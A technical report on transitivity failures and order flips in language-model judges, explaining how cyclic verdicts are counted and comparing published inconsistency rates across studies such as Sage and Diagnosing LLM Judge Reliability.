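# Transitivity failures in language model judges and what they imply for AI overseeing AI

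## What a pairwise AI judge does and why its verdicts should be transitive

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate the outputs of other models. Developers use AI judges because many chatbot tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, have no single correct answer that a program could check, and because human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

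Automated evaluation uses these verdicts to compare models and fill leaderboards. *FairJudge* (2026) lists training as a second use. In AI feedback, a developer trains a model on preferences or scores from another model instead of from people. Debate is an oversight method in which two AI debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. If the judge is a model, the method is only as good as that model's verdicts.

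All of this works best if the verdicts are transitive, but they may not be. A judge can pick answer A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### One verdict, and the other way of judging

Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt gives the judge a user's question and two answers, from "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge must decide which assistant better followed the instructions and answered the question, weighing helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must ignore the order and length of the answers. It writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

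In one of their examples, Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, and the user asks for the total. Assistant A answers $115 and Assistant B answers $295. GPT-4 chose B and said its answer was correct. The true total is $280, which GPT-4 itself calculated when it was given the question without the two answers. The judge had picked the closer of two wrong answers but given a false reason for its choice. A pairwise verdict only compares two outputs, so even a sound one doesn't show whether either output is good.

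The alternative is a pointwise score, a number that the judge gives to one output on its own. Zheng and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10. Reward models, which supply the training signal in much of today's preference training, also work this way. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes them as scoring each response independently, with the higher-scoring response counted as the preferred one.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 10 answers make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences and that absolute scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable and closer to human judgments, which helps explain their popularity. A judge can also give one answer a lower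 score than another and still prefer it in a direct comparison, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) treat as a separate kind of inconsistency in *TrustJudge*.

The most important difference for this report is that scores always produce a transitive ranking. If the judge gives A an 8, B a 7 and C a 5, then A ranks above C without another call to the judge. Pairwise verdicts come from separate calls, and nothing in the procedure stops the judge from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

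### Ties and swapped orders

A judge's verdict may depend on which answer it reads first. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 comparing two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the answer shown first, saying it was more detailed and better organized. When the order was reversed, it preferred the other answer, again for being more detailed. An order flip is a verdict that changes when the same two outputs appear in the opposite order. Position bias is a general tendency to favor one position.

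The common precaution is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. Under the conservative rule of Zheng and colleagues, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and a disagreement counts as a tie. They also mention assigning the positions at random, which requires fewer queries and relies on many comparisons to average out the effect of order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instead expresses the judge's preference as a probability and averages it over both orders.

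Under the conservative rule, a recorded tie can mean either that the judge rated the two answers equal or that it picked a different winner each time. Wang and colleagues use the same rule in their baseline, so some of their ties are reversed verdicts.

### Transitivity and two ways to break it

Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This holds for "taller than" but not for rock, paper, scissors.

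If a judge compares each pair among three outputs once and never declares a tie, its three verdicts can come out in eight ways. Six of these give a ranking, in which one output wins twice, one wins once and one never wins. The other two are called cyclic triples, and in them each output wins once: either A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or all three verdicts are reversed.

In a tournament (the full set of pairwise verdicts on a group of items) with no ties, every cycle of more than three items includes three that form a cycle of their own, called a cyclic triple. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triple. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same step shortens any longer cycle, so a tournament with no ties and no cyclic triples has no cycles. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) accordingly call these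 triples the minimal unit of intransitivity.

Another kind of contradiction, the tie-based violation, occurs when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. Suppose a judge compares three essays worth 76, 73 and 70 points, and declares a tie whenever the gap is under five. It will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the first to the third. The judge fails to treat "equally good" as transitive, but it never prefers a worse essay to a better one, so this violation is milder than a cycle. It still causes trouble for anyone who wants to sort the essays into grades.

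Papers define transitivity failures slightly differently. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts only strict cyclic triples, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Wang and colleagues' "circular" class also includes cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie.

### What a ranking takes for granted

A ranked list is transitive, because placing A above B and B above C also places A above C. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, any ranking of the three must therefore contradict at least one of its verdicts. Giving each item a single reward number has the same problem, because no three numbers satisfy s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A.

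Intransitive verdicts can cause problems even when a developer needs only the best of several outputs. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each output loses to another, so the winner of a knockout depends on which pair meets first. If A and B meet first, A advances and loses to C. If B and C meet first, B advances and loses to A. If C and A meet first, C advances and loses to B.

Some procedures depend on transitivity without testing it. AlpacaEval, a popular automated benchmark, has a judge compare each model with one fixed baseline model and ranks the models by their win rates against it. The judge never compares most of the ranked models with each other. Xu and colleagues point out that ranking them this way assumes the judge's preferences are transitive, and that if they aren't, the ranking can change with the choice of baseline.

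### The Bradley–Terry model

So far each pair has had one fixed verdict. In practice a judge may answer the same question differently on another run, and Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, therefore defines a judging trial as a random process: a question, two responses, a prompt and a set of model settings go in, and A, B or a tie comes out with some probability. The usual way to turn such probabilities into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i one strength, s_i, and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strengths. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states it in this form:

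P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

When the two strengths are equal, the chance P is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. Solving the formula for the gap in strength gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 70% of trials and B to C in 60%. The gap in strength between A and B is then ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the gap between B and C is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If C's strength is set to 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is about 1.25. The model predicts that A beats C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.25)), about 78%, although the judge has never compared the two.

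Setting C's strength to 0 was arbitrary, because the formula uses only the differences between strengths. Strengths therefore only place outputs relative to one another. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistics, that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

With more data the observed frequencies will not agree so neatly, so analysts look for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In the example, A leads C by about 218 points. The fitting procedure still produces strengths when the verdicts form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, it assigns all three items the same strength, as it would if each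 pair had split its matches evenly.

### Transitivity for a judge that varies

When verdicts are random, a judge can violate transitivity even if its underlying preferences are consistently ordered. The probabilities in the example fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Yet if the judge gives one independent verdict for each pair, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.22, or about 9%. The reverse cycle is equally likely, so the judge would produce a cycle on these three items nearly one time in five.

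Statisticians therefore also state transitivity as a condition on probabilities. Cattelan describes three versions, all of which apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. The moderate version requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two given rates, and the strong version requires at least the larger. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the minimum rates for A beating C are 50%, 60% and 70% respectively.

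The Bradley–Terry model always meets the strong condition. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then s_A − s_B and s_B − s_C are both zero or more. Their sum is s_A − s_C, so that gap is at least as large as either. The chance of winning never falls as the gap grows, so A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of the other two win rates. In the example, 78% is above the required 70%.

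The same argument applies to any model that computes the probability of winning as an increasing function of the difference in strengths, a property that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls linear stochastic transitivity. Every such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but not every judge that satisfies it fits such a model. If A beat C in 72% of trials, the judge would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and still depart from the Bradley–Terry prediction. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of data in the broader class that the classical models fit poorly. A bad Bradley–Terry fit is therefore weak evidence that a judge is intransitive.

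The basic model also does not allow ties. Analysts can count a tie as half a win for each side, or add a threshold below which a difference counts as no preference. Cattelan prefers the threshold and notes that the choice can affect results when ties are common.

### Voters and human judges

None of this began with language models. In the late eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority votes can run in a circle even when every voter is consistent. Let three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. (The same can happen to a panel of AI judges.)

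Condorcet's cycles arise from combining several people's preferences. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed testing a single judge's reliability by counting the cyclic triples in that person's comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues have applied their measure to language models that rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Researchers have also used transitivity to check how far to rely on human experts, as in a study cited by Cattelan in which wiring experts said which of two scenarios in an aircraft was riskier.

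Kendall did not regard every cycle as a mistake. He later wrote in *Biometrics* that a preference may weigh several factors at once, and that one reason to compare items in pairs is to reveal such effects. Cattelan similarly writes that when objects have more than one aspect of interest, different aspects can prevail in different comparisons. Such a cycle may accurately reflect the judge's preference in each pair, but it still cannot be turned into a ranking.

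## How cycles are counted

Researchers measure intransitivity in several ways, and the same verdicts can score 10% on one measure and 100% on another. For example, a judge might compare all ten pairs of five answers to one question. The true order of the answers, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A.

### The share of cyclic triples

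Five answers form ten triples, and two of these are cyclic. In one, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. In the other, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A. The share of cyclic triples is therefore 20%.

Kendall and Babington Smith's method finds this number without checking each triple. If three answers do not form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An answer with s_i wins fills that top place in C(s_i, 2) triples, which is the number of ways to choose two of the answers it beat. Subtracting these from the total leaves the number of cyclic triples, T:

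T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s_i, 2)

In the example, A and B have three wins each, C and D have two each, and E has none, so T = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 2.

Their coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), compares T with the largest number of cyclic triples that n answers can form:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T_max is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. A tournament reaches it when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. For five answers, the maximum is 5, reached when each answer wins twice, so the example has a ζ of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. ζ ranges from 0, when there are as many cycles as possible, to 1, when there are none.

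For the same share of cyclic triples, ζ is lower when there are more answers. Pokharel and colleagues rewrite ζ as 1 minus the product of the cyclic share and the factor C(n, 3)/T_max, where n is the number of answers. The factor is 2 for five answers, 2.8 for eight and about 3.6 for thirty, and it approaches 4 as n grows. If 20% of triples are cyclic, ζ is 0.6 with five answers, 0.44 with eight and about 0.28 with thirty.

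### What a coin would score

If a judge ignores the answers and flips a fair coin for every pair, the eight possible outcomes for a triple are equally likely. Two of them are cycles, so on average a quarter of all triples are cyclic, however many answers there are.

*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) treats a judge that flips a coin as one case of a general model. In another case, the better item wins each comparison with the same probability p, however large the gap in quality. A cycle then arises if the judge gets only the best-against-worst pair wrong, with probability p²(1 − p), or gets only that pair right, with probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is p(1 − p), so a judge that is right 90% of the time would make 9% of triples cyclic, and one that is right 70% of the time would make 21% cyclic. A rate just under the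 coin's 25% can therefore come from a judge that does much better than chance.

A coin-flipping judge has an average ζ of 0.5 with five answers and 0.3 with eight, and the average approaches zero only in large tournaments. Its results also vary a lot in small tournaments. Its T has a mean of C(n, 3)/4 and a variance of 3/16 × C(n, 3), which for five answers gives 2.5 cyclic triples with a standard deviation of 1.4. The judge in the example got nine out of ten pairs right, yet its two cyclic triples are well within the range expected from coin flips. With thirty answers, coin flips would produce about 1,015 cyclic triples out of 4,060, with a standard deviation of only 28, so a judge with 20% cyclic triples would be clearly better than chance.

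### Verdicts, answers and inputs

Instead of counting triples, a researcher can find the smallest number of verdicts that would have to be reversed to leave a consistent order. In the example, only one of the ten verdicts has to change, because reversing "D beats A" removes both cycles. A program can try all 120 orders of five answers, but an exact search becomes impractical for long lists.

The minimum doesn't always show which verdict was wrong. If the judge's only mistake had been to prefer C to A, the only cycle would be A over B over C over A, and reversing any of those three verdicts would remove it. If the mistake had been to prefer B to A, there would be no cycle, because the verdicts would fit the order B, A, C, D, E.

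*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this measure. Judges compare six answers to each question, seeing every pair in both orders, and the score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. Each order flip adds at least one change, because no ranking can place A above D and D above A. On the easier of the paper's two sets of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 1.09 changes per question, and its verdicts were inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs, or 1.08 of the 15 pairs per question. Almost all of its score therefore came from order flips. A flipped pair can also hide a cycle, since ranking those two answers either way takes one change.

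Another measure is the share of answers that belong to at least one cycle. Graph theorists call a group of items a strongly connected component if a chain of wins leads from every member to every other. In the example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so these four form one component and E stands alone. The share is therefore 80%. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare judges, and its treatment of ties strongly affects the result.

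The coarsest measure is the share of inputs with at least one cycle. In the example, the only input contains a cycle, so the share is 100%. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* reports this share alongside the share of cyclic triples, for judges that compared eight summaries of each document. Eight summaries form 56 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to count the document. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, 0.8% of triples were cyclic, but a third of documents contained a cycle. The share expected by chance also rises with the number of answers. Coin flips would produce a cycle on 25% of inputs with three answers each, 88% with five and more than 99.9% with eight.

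*TrustJudge*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the share of all sets of four answers (or of five) that contain at least one violation. This ratio lies between the share of triples and the share of inputs. In the example, three of the five possible sets of four include both A and D, and all three contain a cycle, so the ratio is 60%. For sets of five it is 100%. Wang and colleagues chose these sizes because triples gave too few violations to tell judges apart. But larger sets raise the ratio for every imperfect judge, and a judge that flipped a coin would score 62.5% on sets of four.

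The table shows how much these measures depend on which verdict is wrong. In every row the judge makes exactly one mistake in ten.

| The one wrong verdict | Verdicts to change | Cyclic triples | ζ | Answers in a cycle | Sets of four with a cycle | Inputs with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C beats A | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.8 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
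| D beats A | 1 of 10 | 20% | 0.6 | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| E beats A | 1 of 10 | 30% | 0.4 | 100% | 60% | 100% |

A mistake between neighbors leaves no trace, while a mistake between the best and worst answers creates a cycle with every answer in between.

### What ties do to the count

If ties are allowed, each pair has three possible outcomes and each triple has 27. Only 13 of these 27 fit a ranking that allows ties. Two of the other 14 are strict cycles. In six more, one answer beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first and third tie. The last six have two ties and one win.

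*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* avoids the problem by making the judge answer "A" or "B". Wang et al. and Xu et al. both count all 14 patterns as violations.

Recording order flips as ties also changes the count. Suppose the judge in the example prefers whichever of A and D comes first. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the two cycles appear only if D comes before A. If the researcher asks in both orders and counts a disagreement as a tie, A and D tie and both strict cycles disappear, leaving none. But A still beats B, and B still beats D, so A should have beaten D. The same goes for A, C and D. Wang and colleagues would therefore still count both triples as violations.

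Now suppose the judge also flips between C and D. D then ties with both A and C even though A beats C, and this is a tie-based violation. If the researcher had asked about each pair only once, with the earlier letter first, the judge would have ranked A, C and D without contradiction.

A judge that flips a coin on every call shows how large the effect can be. If it sees each pair in both orders, its two verdicts disagree half the time, so half of all pairs become ties. A given answer then wins a given pair with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. Strict cycles fall from 25% of triples to 2 × (1/4)³, or about 3%, while the 14 intransitive patterns together cover 59%, even though the judge still chooses at random.

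If a judge always picks the first answer, its verdict flips whenever the answers are swapped, so the same rule counts every pair as a tie. These ties never contradict each other, and the judge scores 0% on both counts. A low violation rate therefore means little without the rate of order flips.

Yu and colleagues also compare each pair in both orders, and they represent a disagreement as a link in both directions. Suppose a judge ranks the five answers correctly, except that its choice between A and E changes when their order is reversed. The wins link A to E through B, C and D, and the two-way link connects E back to A, so all five answers fall into one component. Yu and colleagues exclude a component only if every pair in it ties, so this one counts and the score is 100%, even though it contains no strict cycle. Their 68% figure for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max is therefore not a rate of strict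 cycles.

Xu and colleagues average the judge's preference probabilities over both answer orders and count any result from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. They tested two OpenAI models as judges on four sets of three models and measured the share of instructions on which the verdicts were intransitive. With the tie band, the rates were 4.0–8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without it, they fell to 0.25–2.9% and 0.25–2.0%, respectively, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, had the lower rate on two of the four sets. They suggest that averaging cancels GPT-3.5-Turbo's strong position bias and leaves probabilities near 50%, where other fixed biases, such as one toward longer answers, can still rank the answers consistently.

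### Measuring with probabilities

Any count of violations needs a cutoff. If A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C, a strict count treats a 49% chance of A beating C the same as a 0% chance. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a "soft" deviation that uses the probabilities themselves. They turn each probability into a gap in strength, s = ln(P / (1 − P)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and predict each pair from the other two:

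Predicted P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_AC − s_BC)))

They then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each prediction with the observed probability, and average the three results. This divergence is zero when two distributions match and reaches ln 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap.

The soft deviation separates mild from severe contradictions, but it measures departure from the Bradley–Terry model, which is a stricter standard than transitivity. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4-Turbo wins 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will win 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The observed rate was 72%, which they call a subtle violation of transitivity. But strong stochastic transitivity only requires at least 68%, so these win rates satisfy it.

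Confident judges score badly on this measure even when their preferences are transitive. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 99%. Because A and B do equally well against C, the model predicts a 50% chance that the judge prefers A to B, rather than 99%, and the soft deviation is about 0.13.

### What makes two rates comparable

A published rate is hard to interpret without the unit counted (triples, sets of four, answers or inputs) and the number of answers per input. With both, a reader can calculate the chance baseline for forced choices and convert a share of cyclic triples into ζ. The reader still can't calculate the share of inputs that contain a cycle, because that depends on whether the cycles are concentrated in a few inputs or spread over many. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* recommends reporting the whole distribution of rates across inputs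 for this reason.

Cycle counts depend just as much on how ties and presentation order are handled. A report should state whether the judge could declare a tie, whether it saw each pair in both orders, and how often the two verdicts disagreed and how that was resolved. The number of calls per pair and the level of averaging also change the result. Xu and colleagues found no strict cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models when they averaged four calls per pair and then averaged over all instructions. When they used one call per pair in random order, a cycle appeared among three of the models.

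Some studies don't ask about every pair. Pokharel and colleagues sampled 40% of pairs in their larger tests, so each triple had a 0.4³, or 6.4%, chance of being complete, meaning that all three of its pairs were judged. The cyclic share of complete triples is still an unbiased estimate of the cyclic share of all triples. But sampling can lower the share of inputs with a cycle and the share of answers that belong to a cycle, because missing verdicts can hide cycles but can't create them.

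The choice of answers can change the rate of cycles even when the judge stays the same. Pokharel and colleagues show this with a Bradley–Terry judge and n items spaced evenly in strength. As items are added at the same spacing, the expected number of cyclic triples grows in proportion to n, but the total number of triples grows with n³, so the cyclic share falls toward zero. Most of the added triples contain pairs that are far apart in strength, which the judge rarely gets wrong. Researchers who report a cycle rate therefore need to state where the answers came from. Feng and colleagues, for instance, build their easier set from six models of very different ability and their harder set from six answers by a single model.

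Publishing the individual verdicts, with the order in which the judge saw each pair, would settle most of these questions. Anyone could then apply the same tie rule to two studies and recompute every measure here except the soft deviation, which also requires the judge's probabilities.

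## How often AI judges contradict themselves

Published rates of intransitivity range from 0% to 83%. Most of that range comes from what researchers count and which answers they show the judge, though some judges are also better than others. When GPT-4o-mini and three open models had to pick a winner from every pair of summaries, about 1–4% of triples were cyclic. Verdicts that change when the two answers swap places are much more common than cycles. In a test of thirteen judges, even the most consistent one changed its verdict this way on one in four difficult pairs.

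### Two judges from 2023

The oldest judges with a measured rate of self-contradiction are GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023. Xu and colleagues had them compare answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, which include information searches and coding problems. For each of four sets of three models, the judges compared the answers from all three pairs of models on every instruction, twice in each order. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

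GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when the three models it compared were similar in strength. Its verdicts were intransitive on 32 instructions (4.0%) when it compared GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B and Mistral 7B, which are far apart on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. This rose to 68 instructions (8.5%) for Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4, which are close together. The rates for the two mixed sets were 4.0% and 6.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed between 21% and 23%, and was lowest on the three similar models.

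GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate of 21–23% is not directly comparable to the 25% expected from coin flips, because that baseline applies to forced choices and nearly all of the model's violations depend on the tie band. The model's sensitivity to answer order is better evidence that it was a poor judge. On more than 96% of instructions, it changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

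### Cycles among summaries

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 as judges of summaries. For each of 30 documents, each model compared eight machine-written summaries in pairs on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked about every pair three times.

Across the four criteria, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, yet between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. The paper presents this contrast as widespread inconsistency that a low average conceals. Part of it is arithmetic, since each document has 56 triples and so 56 chances for a cycle. If each triple were cyclic with probability r, independently of the others, the share of documents with a cycle would be

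1 − (1 − r)^56

For coherence, the results compare with that formula as follows.

| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle if evenly spread | Documents with a cycle, observed | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% | 2 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% | 17 of 56 |

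Llama's cycles show almost no clustering. The model produced 13 or 14 across ten documents, never more than two in one document, which is about what an even spread would give. GPT-4o-mini's shortfall is two or three documents out of 30 and could easily be due to chance.

Mistral's cycles do cluster. At its rate, an even spread would have put a cycle in 27 of the 30 documents, but only 15 had one. A single document had 17 of its roughly 69 cyclic triples, about a quarter. Eight summaries can form at most 20 cyclic triples, and coin flips would produce 14 on average, so Mistral's verdicts on that document were no more consistent than coin flips. Its average of 4.1% does not show this. Qwen falls in between, with cycles in 15 documents, compared with about 21 under an even spread.

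The formula is approximate because triples share verdicts. Each pair of summaries belongs to six triples, so one wrong verdict between the best and the worst summary creates six cycles. Cycles would therefore cluster somewhat in some documents even if the judge's mistakes were spread evenly across them.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* also concludes that the criterion matters more than the judge, but its cycle rates vary more by judge than by criterion. They range from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral when averaged over the four criteria, and from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency when averaged over the four judges. The paper's conclusion rests more on a separate test, in which the judges scored each summary on its own.

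### Thirteen judges on easy and hard answers

Feng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using a test suite they call Sage. Its 650 questions come from an existing benchmark and real chatbot conversations. Each question has 15 pairs of answers, and judges see each pair in both orders, so a full run on one set of answers takes 19,500 verdicts. Most of the thirteen judges date from 2025, and a few from 2024.

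The easy set mixes answers from six models of very different ability. The hard set uses only answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resembles AI feedback, where a judge compares several outputs of one model.

Sage reports two numbers for each judge. The first is the share of pairs with an order flip, including pairs where the judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The second is the number of verdicts per question that must change to produce a consistent ranking. Most of the second number comes from order flips rather than transitivity failures.

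Each flip forces at least one change, and no two pairs share a verdict, so the changes add up. With 15 pairs per question,

changes per question ≥ 15 × flip rate

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a flip rate of 25.0% on the hard set, and flips alone require at least 3.75 of the 4.08 total changes. The last column of the table gives this minimum for every judge.

| Judge | Flips, easy | Changes, easy | Flips, hard | Changes, hard | Minimum due to flips, hard |
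|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 1.33 | 26.9% | 4.35 | 4.04 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 1.49 | 33.1% | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 1.92 | 38.8% | 6.08 | 5.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 1.76 | 39.6% | 6.36 | 5.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 2.45 | 41.3% | 6.44 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 2.09 | 41.5% | 6.57 | 6.23 |
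| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 2.38 | 46.7% | 7.45 | 7.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 4.43 | 46.4% | 7.69 | 6.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 2.49 | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 2.50 | 50.2% | 7.87 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 2.24 | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

Flips account for 89–98% of each model's total on the hard set and at least 94% on the easy set. Sage therefore mainly tests whether a judge keeps its verdict when the order changes.

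For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at most about one hard question in six can contain a strict cycle among three unflipped pairs. Such a cycle requires reversing at least one preference that the judge gave in both orders, which means changing both verdicts. The judge has only 0.33 changes per question left after flips, enough for one such reversal on one question in six.

However, the remainder cannot be used to rank the judges, because flipped pairs can hide cycles. Llama 3.1 8B has a smaller remainder than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.27 changes per question, but it flips on 57% of pairs. If flips were independent, only 8% of Llama's triples would have no flipped pairs and so be able to show a strict cycle, compared with 42% of Gemini's.

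The average flip rate across the thirteen models rises from 15% on the easy set to 41% on the hard one. Model size and release date predict flip rates poorly. Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest judges, flipped less often on hard pairs than GPT-5-Chat or DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper's abstract gives a rate of nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but that fits only Gemini, since GPT-5-Chat flipped on 43.6%.

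These averages are stable even though many single verdicts are not. When Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B ten times, its flip rate had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. To check whether Gemini's style affected the result, they also replaced Gemini's hard answers with ones written by Qwen3 235B, and Qwen3 4B's flip rate went from 38.8% to 38.6%. They report this check only for Qwen3 4B, so it is unclear whether the two best performers, both Gemini models, had an advantage in judging Gemini's answers.

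### The human baseline

Twenty graduate-level annotators judged the answers to a sample of 50 questions, taking an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard set. On hard pairs, their verdicts differed between the two orders of the answers 33.2% of the time, so they appear less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro and about as consistent as Qwen3 235B.

The comparison is unfair to the humans because a different person judged each order. Feng and colleagues did this so that nobody could repeat a remembered verdict, but it means that human "flips" include ordinary disagreement between two people, while a model's flips are the same judge contradicting itself. The paper cites earlier studies in which human annotators agreed on 66% and 63% of comparisons. Disagreement of 34–37% is close to the 33.2% human flip rate in Sage, so differences of opinion could explain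 nearly all of the human flips.

A closer equivalent would show each order to a different AI judge. Yagubyan compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini on 29 pairs of good answers, with 50 trials per pair, which average out most of the randomness within each judge. The two judges agreed on the winner in 76% of the pairs.

Mixing annotators also affects the second Sage number. Order flips account for 4.98 of the humans' 6.52 changes per hard question, which leaves 1.54, far more than for any model. The verdicts on one question came from several people, and even consistent people can produce a cycle together when their tastes differ, as in Condorcet's paradox. The baseline therefore measures the noise in a pool of human labels, and how often one person would contradict themselves on these answers remains unmeasured.

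### Why two other figures are so high

Yu and colleagues report a rate of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, an Alibaba model from early 2025. This is the average across five parts of AlpacaEval, where rates ranged from 64% to 75%. Each question had answers from seven models. The older and much smaller Qwen2.5 7B had rates of 79–83%.

The 67.96% figure is the share of answers that are in a cycle. Order flips count as two-way links, so a judge could reach this figure without a single strict cycle. That makes it more comparable to Sage's flip rates than to the 0.8–4.1% of cyclic triples among summaries. Even the flip rates use a different unit, however, and one flip can put many answers in a cycle.

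Wang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B had at least one transitivity violation in 15.22% of five-answer sets, including violations that involve ties. Their questions come from two chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. The same model's rate among summaries was between 0.8% and 3.3%. A set of five contains ten triples, so if violations fell evenly and independently, a rate of 1.6% per triple would produce the 15.22%. For sets of four, which contain four triples, they report 7.23%, which under the same assumption is equivalent to about 1.9% per triple.

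So the two studies may not disagree about Llama. But the conversion gives a low estimate, because clustering would mean more violations per triple for the same share of sets. Wang and colleagues also chose answers spread evenly over every rating level, which makes many of the pairs easy to judge.

In their other results, the rate varied among judges from 2024. On sets of five, it was 24.3% for GPT-4o, 37.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 54.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 did worse than the original, at 64.0%.

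### Differences between tasks

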